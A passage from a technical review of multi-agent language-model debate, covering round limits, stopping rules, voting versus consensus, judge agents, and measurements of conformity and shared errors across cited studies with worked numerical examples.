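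Much of this improvement may not have required a peer. Both agents did better after the exchange than after reflecting on their own answers in only 9 of the 21 pairings. In one pairing, Llama 3 scored 66.5% after the exchange and 65.7% after reflection, while Gemma 2 scored 76.7% and 72.5%. A larger model then settled their disagreements, and the final score was 79.7%, but that model scored 79.2% by itself. This comparison supports trying one exchange on such questions but doesn't show whether a second would help.

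Across these tasks, the case for holding a first exchange is the strongest, and later exchanges have small, inconsistent effects. The random-peer panels of Wang and colleagues fit this pattern, since three of the four models scored higher at round 3 than at round 14. A sparse network is a reason to allow more rounds, because an answer may need several exchanges to reach every agent.

### Why long debates contain more errors

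When debates can stop early, the long ones usually contain more wrong answers. Hard questions produce disagreement, which prolongs the debate, and they also get more wrong answers however long the agents talk. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors.

Suppose a program stops 80 of 100 debates after round 2 because the agents agree, and 72 of those answers are right. The other 20 debates continue to round 5, and 10 end with the right answer. The error rate is 10% in the short debates and 50% in the long ones. But if only 8 of the 20 long debates had the right answer at round 2, the additional rounds raised their accuracy from 40% to 50%, and banning long debates because of their error rate would result in two fewer correct answers.

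The useful comparison is between different rounds of the same debate. A program can store every answer, compute the vote that would have resulted from stopping at each round, and count how many questions each further round changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Researchers who count mistakes in the messages themselves also have to divide by the number of messages, because a debate with twice as many messages has twice as many chances for an error.

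The same confound affects measures of instability. *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied "debate collapse", in which a panel settles on faulty reasoning. In each panel, five different models wrote first answers and then revised them in five exchanges. Each debate received an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 that averages the variety of answers over all rounds, the disagreement left at the end, and the share of agents whose removal would change the result.

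On GSM8K's school maths problems, the score averaged 0.67 in debates that ended wrong and 0.09 in those that ended right. The gap is large enough to make the score useful for finding answers that need checking. It doesn't show that instability caused the failures, because a difficult problem could make the agents both change their minds and answer incorrectly. Testing for a causal effect would require varying how long or how freely the agents debate the same questions.

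### A fixed limit or an early stop

With a fixed limit, every question gets the same number of rounds. Compute use is predictable, and the program doesn't have to compare answers while the debate is running. But agents keep rereading easy questions they have already answered correctly.

Adaptive stopping ends some debates sooner. Suppose 70% of five-agent panels agree on their first answers, 20% agree after one exchange and 10% continue to a limit of three exchanges. With the message lengths used above, the average debate then uses the equivalent of about 9 separate samples instead of 31. When Lin and colleagues' two teams still disagreed at their limit of three exchanges, the program picked the solution that had changed less in the last exchange, on the assumption that a stable team is more confident.

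Two common signals to stop are a majority answer that stays the same for two rounds and a low level of disagreement. Tang and colleagues measure disagreement as the share of agent pairs whose answers differ. If three of five agents answer 10 to the fence question and two answer 11, six of the ten pairs differ, so disagreement is 0.6. With a four-to-one split, disagreement is 0.4.

The signals can conflict. If the three-to-two split lasts for two rounds, a rule based on a stable majority stops and returns 10. A rule that waits for disagreement to fall below 0.2 continues, which gives the two agents with the right answer another chance to persuade a third. But those two agents could also switch to a wrong answer in the extra round.

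Neither signal protects against a mistake that most of the panel shares. Suppose the correct answer is 11, but four of five agents start with 10, and the fifth starts with 11 and switches to 10 after reading the others' responses. The majority answer is 10 in both rounds and disagreement falls from 0.4 to 0, so both rules stop the debate on the wrong answer. If all five agents start with 10, a rule that checks for agreement before the first exchange stops the debate before any discussion. More rounds are unlikely to help either, because no agent would be arguing for 11.

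Agents agree on wrong answers often enough to matter. More than a third of the wrong answers in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro debates were unanimous. Li, Duan and colleagues classified 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistaken assumptions. Because they examined only failures, their figure doesn't show how often agents that agree are wrong.

Agreement can still be a good signal on average. Tang and colleagues tested panels in which one agent deliberately introduced subtle errors into questions about popular misconceptions. When they kept only the half of the debates with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was as high as 100%. The value of a stopping signal therefore depends on how often the panel agrees on a wrong answer for the questions it will face. A designer can measure this by letting a random sample of agreeing panels run to the round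 limit and checking their answers against known solutions.

### Choosing a limit on held-out questions

The designer needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face, split into one set for choosing the round limit and another for testing that choice. A few hundred questions in each set would be reasonable, because the differences between later rounds are small.

1. Run every debate in the first set to the longest limit that the budget would allow, such as five rounds, without any early stopping. Store each agent's answer and the tokens used in every round.

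2. Run a reflection control with the same agents and number of rounds.

3. For each possible limit, calculate the accuracy of the vote, the number of wrong unanimous answers and the total tokens. Count the questions that each added round fixed separately from those it spoiled.

4. Replay the adaptive rules on the stored answers. A program can do this without running any new debates, since a decision to stop at round 3 can't change what the agents wrote in rounds 1 to 3.

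5. Choose the shortest limit that no later round clearly beats, and test it once on the second set against a vote over as many separate samples as its tokens would buy.

Suppose the vote on 300 questions is right 222 times in round 1, 236 in round 2, 238 in round 3 and 235 in round 4. Round 2 corrected 20 wrong answers and made 6 right answers wrong. If rounds 1 and 2 were equally accurate, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Round 3 corrected 8 answers and made 6 wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The designer should choose two rounds, even though round 3 has the highest score, unless a real gain of two correct answers in 300 would justify a third round.

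The second set matters because the best of many options often looks better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. A simple search produced a false winner 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested search, which keeps selection separate from the final test. Trying five round limits with four stopping rules also gives 20 options.

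The chosen limit is specific to the models, prompts, network and questions used to test it. Replacing the model can change both how often agents switch answers and the panel's initial accuracy, so the designer should repeat the test after an upgrade. A stronger model may need fewer rounds because fewer of its first answers need correcting.

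## Turning the discussion into one answer

When the last round ends, the program has an answer from every agent and must return just one. It can count votes, require the agents to agree, or appoint a judge agent. Voting was the most common method in the survey by Motger and colleagues, although a judge decided the result in about two in five designs.

### Three consensus rules and four voting rules

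Besides testing separate drafting, Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules on panels of three Llama 3 agents.

| Rule | What each agent does | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority consensus | Says whether it agrees with the previous message | More than 50% agree |
| Supermajority consensus | The same | More than 66% agree |
| Unanimity | The same | All agree |
| Simple voting | Votes for one solution | Most votes |
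| Approval voting | Votes for as many solutions as it likes | Most votes |
| Cumulative voting | Divides a fixed number of points among the solutions | Most points |
| Ranked voting | Ranks every solution from best to worst | Lowest sum of ranks |

Under a consensus rule, the discussion ends as soon as enough agents agree, and the last agent writes the shared answer. Under a voting rule, the agents talk for three rounds, each writes a final solution, and they all vote on a numbered list of the solutions. A tie leads to another round and another vote. If no solution has won after five rounds, the program returns the first agent's solution.

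With three agents, majority and supermajority consensus are the same rule, because two votes out of three (66.7%) clear both thresholds. Their scores still differed by up to 3.9 points on the same task, so a gap of that size between any two rules could be due to chance.

Approval voting often failed to produce a result. On MMLU, 59% of discussions that used it ran to the round limit because the agents approved most of the solutions and the votes tied. Simple voting produced a winner on the first attempt 99% of the time.

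### Five ballots, two winners

Five agents have finished discussing the fence question, and the list of solutions contains 10, 11 and 12 posts. Three agents rank 10 first, 11 second and 12 third. The other two rank 11 first and 12 second, and put 10 last because it leaves one end of the fence without a post.

| Answer | First choices | Ranks from the five agents | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
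| 10 | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 9 |
| 11 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 13 |

Simple voting returns 10, while ranked voting returns 11. Ranked voting counts how firmly the two agents reject 10, which happens to help here. If the majority had been right, ranked voting would have overturned a correct answer on the same ballots.

The result also depends on the answer 12, which no agent put first. Without it, 10 has a rank sum of 7 and 11 has a rank sum of 8, so ranked voting returns 10. A designer who uses ranks therefore has to control which answers are on the list. In Kaesberg and colleagues' set-up, the list has one entry per agent, so the same answer can appear twice and split its supporters' votes. Merging identical answers before the vote avoids this.

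The experiments give no reason to prefer ranked voting. Simple voting scored higher on four of the six tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model and on four of the six with the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks

The next table compares the average of the consensus rules with the average of the voting rules, leaving out approval voting. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA mainly test knowledge, while StrategyQA, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR test reasoning. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSR is a set of long murder mysteries. The single answers come from one agent that reasons step by step. SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and the other scores are accuracy in per cent.

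| Task | 8B, single | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, single | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

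Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. With the 8B model, consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks and voting led by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that the repeated checks in consensus catch factual errors, while voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning.

Two thirds of the 13.2 points come from MuSR, where the 8B model failed to follow the prompt when it answered alone or under a consensus rule. With the 70B model, which did follow the prompt, voting trailed by 1.3 points instead of leading by 26.4, so this part of the result reflects instruction-following rather than how panels should decide.

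The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was similar with both models, at 13.1 points and then 13.5. In the 8B results, voting did better on questions that the passage answers, and consensus did better on questions that it doesn't. Requiring stricter agreement raised scores on the unanswerable questions further. Consensus panels may simply declare more questions unanswerable. If so, the better rule depends on whether an invented answer does more harm than a missed one.

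With the 70B model, consensus's lead on the knowledge tasks shrank to 0.7 points. A single answer from that model beat both averages on all three tasks.

Consensus panels also had less discussion than voting panels, finishing after 1.4 rounds on average compared with 3.4. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased, so some of the lead consensus has on knowledge tasks may come from stopping sooner. Applying both kinds of rule to the same stored answers at the same round would remove this difference in discussion length.

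### Legal questions and model size

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared consensus with voting on legal questions. Three agents read articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decided whether a statement about the law was true. The consensus rule required all three agents to agree, or two of them if the discussion reached the round limit. The voting rule used ranked votes after a fixed discussion of about three rounds. The table shows average accuracy over three years of test questions.

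| Model | Single answer | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models, and voting did better with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that capable models correct one another when they have to agree, whereas weaker models give in to the first or dominant argument, and voting protects them from this.

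Their own results make ability an unlikely cause, because they favour opposite rules for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which were almost equally accurate alone. Size fits the pattern better, but only if it means total parameters, because the 30B model activates about 3 billion parameters for each word, fewer than the 8B model uses.

The pattern may also be due to chance. The three test sets have 264 questions in total, and the winning rule led by the equivalent of 6 to 13 questions, depending on the model. If each of the four models had favoured a rule at random, this exact split would occur one time in 16. The Llama 3 results also point the other way on knowledge tasks, where consensus's lead shrank when Kaesberg and colleagues moved to a much larger model.

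Nguyen and colleagues read transcripts and found many more expressions of doubt in the failures of weaker models. This shows how some debates went wrong, but not which rule caused the failures. A direct test would count how often agents abandoned right answers under each rule.

They also varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to five, using only Qwen3-8B, and accuracy tended to fall as rounds increased. In one transcript, all three agents gave the right answer in round 1. One then objected that the statement contained an exception missing from the article, and all three switched to the wrong answer. Consensus panels can avoid some of this loss by stopping once they agree. But early stopping can't explain the whole pattern either, because Qwen3-8B, the only model shown to lose accuracy with longer discussion, was more accurate with the vote than with consensus.

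### What happens when agents must agree

A later experiment separated discussion from the requirement to agree. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific development. Three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, read the arguments, answered separately and then deliberated. The researchers prompted some judges with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one, and balanced the panels so that accuracy would start near 50%.

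When the judges had to reach consensus, deliberation lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time when they had to agree, compared with 25.1% when they didn't. Panels that voted without deliberating reached an accuracy of 53.8%, and weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised accuracy to 55.3%.

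Claude Sonnet 4 is far more capable than an 8B model, so forced agreement can harm strong models too. Forced agreement also hides how divided the agents were, which a vote records.

Discussion without a consensus requirement raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on a mixed panel of seven judges drawn from five models. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. Carro and colleagues did not test forced consensus on mixed panels. Until someone does, the safer design is to let the agents talk if that helps, then take a vote.

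### What the judge reads and whether it took part

A judge that sees only the answers 10, 10 and 11 has to solve the fence problem itself. If it also sees the arguments, it can check whether "ten gaps plus one" is sound. A summary saves tokens but may leave out the step that matters, especially if the summarizer has made the same mistake as the majority.

Reading the discussion can also make a reviewer less critical. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a panel's final answer and asked whether they agreed with it. Agents that also read the discussion objected about 10% less often overall and 60% less often on StrategyQA. Having fewer objections did little harm, however, because replacing the answers that agents objected to did not improve results overall, and on the reasoning tasks it made the result worse in 3% of cases.

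In that test, the prompt described each reviewer as a participant in the discussion. A judge that actually took part has its own earlier answer in its context, and if it is also the hub of a star, the panel depends on it both to relay messages and to choose the final answer. None of these experiments compares a participant judge with an outside judge while keeping everything else the same. Using a fresh run of the model as the judge, with no earlier messages in its history, at least removes the judge's own answer from the evidence.

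*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges do badly when the debaters have the wrong instructions. In its main task, two different models debate whether a GPT-4 response contains a mistake, and another run of the first debater's model gives the verdict.

They compared three sets of instructions for debaters. Competitive debaters defend opposite verdicts, and consensus-seeking debaters try to agree. Collaborative debaters add missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program also checks that their quotations match the source exactly.

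Their objection to consensus can be shown with simple arithmetic. An ideal judge starts with even odds that the response contains a mistake. Agent A quotes a line that is four times as probable if there is a mistake, and agent B makes a point that is twice as probable if there isn't. The odds become 4/2, or 2 to 1 in favour of a mistake. If A drops its evidence to agree with B, the judge hears only B's point, and the odds become 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal judge never gains from such filtering, though a longer discussion can still mislead real judges.

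The F2 score combines the share of real mistakes a method finds with the share of its flagged mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to finding mistakes. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B, collaborative debate had an F2 score of 83.5, consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0.

F2 can give a high score to a judge that raises too many false alarms. In a separate run on checking maths problems, the published scores imply that collaborative debate found every mistake, but about 36% of its alarms were false. GPT-4o-mini alone found 98% of the mistakes with 34% false alarms, so debate changed little. The gain was clearer in checking verdicts on whether a question could be answered, where the share of mistakes found rose from 78% to 90% without a higher share of false alarms.

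Chen and colleagues also compared debate with votes over repeated samples from both models. The vote levelled off at about 82, while collaborative debate reached 86.3 in that run. Over ten separate runs, debate averaged 83.5, a much smaller lead. Debate with a judge therefore does not always underperform, but its advantage over a vote with many samples is modest even on a task that suits it.

### Whether the judge may overrule a majority

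If the judge can overrule a majority, it can rescue a correct minority or discard a correct majority. Let m be the share of split votes in which the minority is right. Let h be the chance that the judge overrules the majority in those cases, and f the chance that it does so in the others. If the majority is right whenever the minority is wrong, overruling raises accuracy only when mh is greater than (1 − m)f, or

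h / f > (1 − m) / m

If the minority is right in a quarter of split votes, the judge has to be more than three times as likely to side with a right minority as with a wrong one, and more than nine times as likely if the minority is right in only a tenth.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured this with three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The panel answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and revised its answers twice. It split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those. The majority vote was right 74.3% of the time, and a perfect judge would have raised that to 84.3%.

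| Who may overrule the majority | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the full discussion | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| A small trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| A rule that always sides with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |

With m = 175/686, the required ratio is 511/175, or 2.9. GPT-4o overruled 40% of the majorities it should have and 18% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. It identified correct minorities better than chance, but not reliably enough to justify acting on its verdicts. The classifier overruled only 22% of the majorities it should have and under 2% of the others, a ratio of nearly 13.

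The classifier is a set of decision trees with 22 inputs, including how often agents changed position and how many endorsements each side received. Eight of the inputs come from GPT-4o, which rated the reasoning without seeing the right answer. Without those eight, the classifier overruled correctly 32 times and incorrectly 7 times, so most of its benefit came from how the agents behaved.

He and colleagues say the judge failed because it shared the agents' blind spots. That is plausible, particularly since one agent was GPT-4o-mini, but they did not test it with judges from other families. The comparison also favours the classifier, which learned from questions with known answers. The researchers set its threshold separately for each benchmark to maximise the gain, using the same questions they used for scoring. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of only 1.08 points.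 GPT-4o had no threshold, and it might have done better if the program had required high confidence before letting it overrule.

The count of wrong overrulings may also be too high. The rule that always sides with the minority has 511 of them, one for every split in which the minority was wrong. In some of those splits the majority may have been wrong too, and replacing one wrong answer with another loses no correct answers. The judge's net loss of 24 answers could therefore be an overestimate.

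A program can sometimes overturn a majority without a judge or any training. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 separate samples per question from a very small model and divided them into 16 groups. Each group kept part of its vote for its own answer and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. It kept more if its samples agreed.

For example, ten groups answer 10 and each keeps 20% of its vote, while six groups answer 11 and each keeps 80%. If every group splits the rest evenly between the two camps, and this repeats until there is nothing left to pass on, 11 ends up with about 12 of the 16 votes. On 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, this method was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote. Sakai and colleagues counted every tied vote as wrong, so part of the gain may come from breaking ties. They also used separate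 samples, so the result may not carry over to agents that have read one another's answers, which might all sound confident.

### Human and model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed human judges the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. When people instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, their accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

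Results for model judges were mixed. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no clear change. With planted beliefs, which made half the judges start out misinformed, GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%.

The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. Some models corrected their judgments, and the people finished at 57.6% on questions where guessing would score 50%. The study shows that people learned something from these debates, but it can't show that they judge more accurately than models, because it balanced its human groups so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief, a handicap the models didn't have.

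Voting worked best for groups of people, as it did for groups of models. The accuracy of a vote over people's separate verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. They were judging debaters who argued assigned sides, rather than peers who were free to change their minds.

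### When a judge is worth adding

A judge is most likely to be right when it can check the arguments, for example by comparing a quotation with its source, repeating a calculation or running code. The classifier built by He and colleagues did best on GSM8K's school maths problems, where all 11 of its overrulings were right. On common-sense questions, where several answers can sound reasonable, only three of five were right. In the fence example, a judge can list the positions from 0 to 30 metres and count them, whatever the majority answered.

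A judge is useful when outputs are open-ended. If five agents write five different summaries, a program cannot select one by counting matching answers, but a judge can choose the best summary or combine several. The agents can also vote on a numbered list of the summaries, as in the work of Kaesberg and colleagues, which avoids depending on a single judge.

The judge should also make different mistakes from the panel, and choosing a model with a different name doesn't guarantee that. To test a candidate judge, a designer can collect questions with known answers that the panel's majority got wrong, then see how often the candidate gets them right alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, swapping the two debaters' places, which also changed the judge's model, moved the collaborative score only from 86.3 to 86.2 but raised the competitive score from 56.4 to 80.2. The choice of judge seems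 to matter most when the debaters are trying to win.

A strong judge may not need the panel. In Ki and colleagues' tests on social customs, the larger model did almost as well by itself. A necessary baseline is therefore the judge's own answer to the question, given without seeing the discussion.

Before letting a judge overrule the majority, the designer can test it on questions with known answers, recording what it would have changed while still returning the majority's answer. If the judge would have corrected 40 answers and spoiled 30, luck alone would produce a lead that large about one time in seven. Luck would produce a lead of 45 to 25 only about one time in a hundred, so that result would justify letting the judge overrule the majority on similar questions.

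## Checking whether agreement is evidence

A deliberation protocol returns an answer and usually a count of the agents that support it. Discussion can turn a 2–1 vote into a 3–0 vote without adding any reason to believe the answer, yet people are likely to trust the 3–0 vote more. A test of the protocol therefore has to measure how well agreement predicts that the answer is correct.

### What accuracy and agreement rates leave out

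In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of GLM-4.6 debate 200 MMLU-Pro questions and compared the majority answers before and after debate.

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

The debate made six correct answers wrong and corrected five others, but these changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score, which moved from 76.0% to 75.5%. Counting how often agents change their answers also doesn't show whether they changed to right or wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, yet debate overturned 2.2% of Sonnet's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

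The agreement rate rises whether the agents converge on right answers or wrong ones. *Think More or Read More?* explains that the correlation between agents' errors shows whether they are wrong on the same questions, but not whether they choose the same wrong answer. If three agents answer the fence question with 9, 10 and 12, all wrong, the user can see from their disagreement that the answer needs checking. If all three answer 10, the user gets no warning. The agents' right-or-wrong scores are identical in both cases, so only counting how often all the agents give the same wrong answer can tell the cases apart.

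### Debate against reflection on 2,400 questions

Batra and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these effects. They used 2,400 questions, with 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and when to refuse a request; 1,700 of the questions have a reference answer. In each panel, three copies of one small open model answered and then revised their answers in three exchanges.

The reflection control used the same instructions without any peer's text, so agents in the debate also had more to read.

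| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective voters after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The paper calls the first vote compute-matched, but that vote pooled only three answers, so a vote that used as many tokens as the debate might have erased the other gains too.

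After debate, the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer rose from 6.6% to 9.8% with Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% with Llama. Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 10.8% of questions after debate, and about nine in ten of those errors were unanimous. A user who checked only split votes would have missed these. When Qwen's initial majority answer was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on it 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection.

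These accuracy and unanimity figures exclude numerical questions and any question on which a program couldn't read every agent's answer. The second exclusion matters because agents most often failed to give a readable answer on their first attempt. When Batra and colleagues counted those failures as errors, debate appeared to gain about three points over the first vote.

They also ran twelve exchanges on 600 of the questions. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. Selecting these questions makes the agents look more independent than they are overall, but it does so in both runs, so the difference between the runs is still informative.

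Wrong unanimity on these questions was 40% for Qwen after twelve exchanges (95% interval 27% to 56%) and 21% after reflection (9% to 35%). Each figure is based on only about 45 panels. The long debates are therefore better evidence of lost independence than of any particular rate of shared error.

### When an agent settles on its new answer

An agent that switches to a peer's answer usually writes out reasons. Batra and colleagues tested whether those reasons came before the decision. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut off the text before any reasoning, and made the model choose an option immediately. If it chose the same answer as the full response, they counted that answer as already fixed.

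With Qwen, 65.4% of changed answers were already fixed after debate, compared with 22.3% after reflection. The rates were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Replacing the missing reasoning with neutral text of the same length barely changed Qwen's results. Replacing it with reasoning about another question shrank the difference between debate and reflection to 4.6 points, mainly by raising the reflection rate to 48.0%, so this second control is hard to interpret.

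An agent that decides early may not have copied blindly, because it had already read its peers' arguments and a model can respond to an argument while reading it. But if the answer was fixed before the agent wrote anything, its written explanation is weak evidence that it checked their reasoning.

### What gives a message its influence

Peers' reasoning had a larger effect than their bare answers on Gemma as well as Qwen, accounting for 60% of the two effects combined on Gemma and 69% on Qwen. A full message, with both reasoning and answer, had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects on Llama and a smaller one on Gemma.

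Relabelling a peer's text as the agent's own also made the agent more likely to choose its answer, multiplying the odds by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Choi and colleagues had found that labels usually pushed agents the other way, towards their peers. The two studies used different models, and Choi and colleagues counted answers given after the agents had reasoned, whereas Batra and colleagues measured preferences before any reasoning. A designer can't assume either effect without testing for it.

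In another test, the prompt described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. A strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

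These results come from three models with at most about 10 billion parameters, in fully connected panels of three. Some of the answers scored as correct are judgments about when a model should refuse or abstain, and Claude Opus 5 wrote some of the questions and labels without independent human checks. The effects may differ in size for larger models or other networks.

### Larger models and conflicting results

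*Not All Flips Are Conformity* ran a similar comparison with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents revised once, and only on questions where their first answers differed.

| Procedure | Majority right | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers only | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

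Without a reflection control, debate would appear to have gained 1.1 points. Replacing reflection with full debate corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens. On the disputed questions, 45.9% of individual agents' answers were right after debate, compared with 42.2% after reflection, but the extra right answers didn't improve the majority vote.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debate in panels of ten small-model agents on hard maths and exam questions, and found that revising alone consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost. In the worst case, for 32.3% of the questions, at least one agent had given the right answer but the plurality vote discarded it.

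Li, Liu and Yuen provide the main evidence on the other side. Across 6,925 debates by 14 models, debate corrected the first vote 804 times and turned a correct majority wrong 251 times. Its net benefit over always returning the first vote was about 8 points, far more than in the other studies. Part of that benefit may come from how they counted first votes, since they dropped unreadable answers and broke ties alphabetically. In a separate test, they used models that reason at length before answering and started debate and private revision from the same first answers. Debate ended with more right answers, so a designer using such models shouldn't assume that private revision will match it.

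### Whether the consensus came from the exchange

A reflection control shows what agents do without peers. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a complementary test that varies the opinions with which a group starts. Each agent rates a claim from 0 to 100, and the researcher repeats the discussion from several different starting averages. In Yang's model, the group's final average is

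final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

Here p is the model's prior opinion and κ is the weight of that prior in the outcome. When κ is 0, the agents average one another's opinions. When κ is 1, they end at p wherever they start, so their agreement reflects the model's prior.

Suppose groups starting at 20 and 80 finish at 62 and 68. The difference between them has shrunk from 60 points to 6, so 1 − κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.9. Solving for p gives about 67. The agents in both groups would report a consensus, but the discussion contributed little to the value they agreed on.

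Yang tested four commercial models on six claims. On debatable claims, such as those about remote work, all four finished close to the average of their starting opinions. On "the Earth is flat", groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their starting average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed within a point of it. Chuang and colleagues (2023) had attributed consensus in simulated societies to the models' tendency towards accuracy. Yang argues that this explanation mixes two separate effects, averaging on open questions and the model's prior on settled ones.

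The test measures where agreement comes from, not whether it is correct. When asked what share of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen3.7-Max agents always moved to about 71%, the right answer, which one agent could have given without discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro groups mostly kept their starting average, even when it was far from 71%, so their consensus came from the exchange but was wrong.

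Yang's results also count against testing influence with only one peer. DeepSeek responded most to a single peer's number but hardly moved when a group disagreed with it in written arguments. Claude showed the reverse pattern. Across 16 models, those that responded more to a written group tended to finish a six-agent discussion with a smaller spread of opinions (correlation −0.70). The groups were small and most conditions had only three to five runs, but it is still sound practice to test agents in the format that the panel will use.

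### How much confidence a vote deserves

Separate answers aren't fully independent evidence either. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models that never read one another's answers. Repeated samples from one model were nearly copies, with a median correlation of 1.00, while open models from different families averaged about 0.6. These are correlations in the underlying tendency to err, so they aren't interchangeable with the correlation r used to count effective voters.

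Li and Hai derive the error that remains however many voters are added. If each voter is right with probability P and their underlying errors have correlation ρ, it is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(P) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With P = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, a single voter is wrong 20% of the time and an unlimited panel is still wrong about 14% of the time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether the winning answer's share of the vote is a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. If it were, answers with 80% of the vote would be right 80% of the time. They built agents from four small models and five prompting styles, then compared agents answering separately with agents using debate, a chain, a hub or a tree on five benchmarks.

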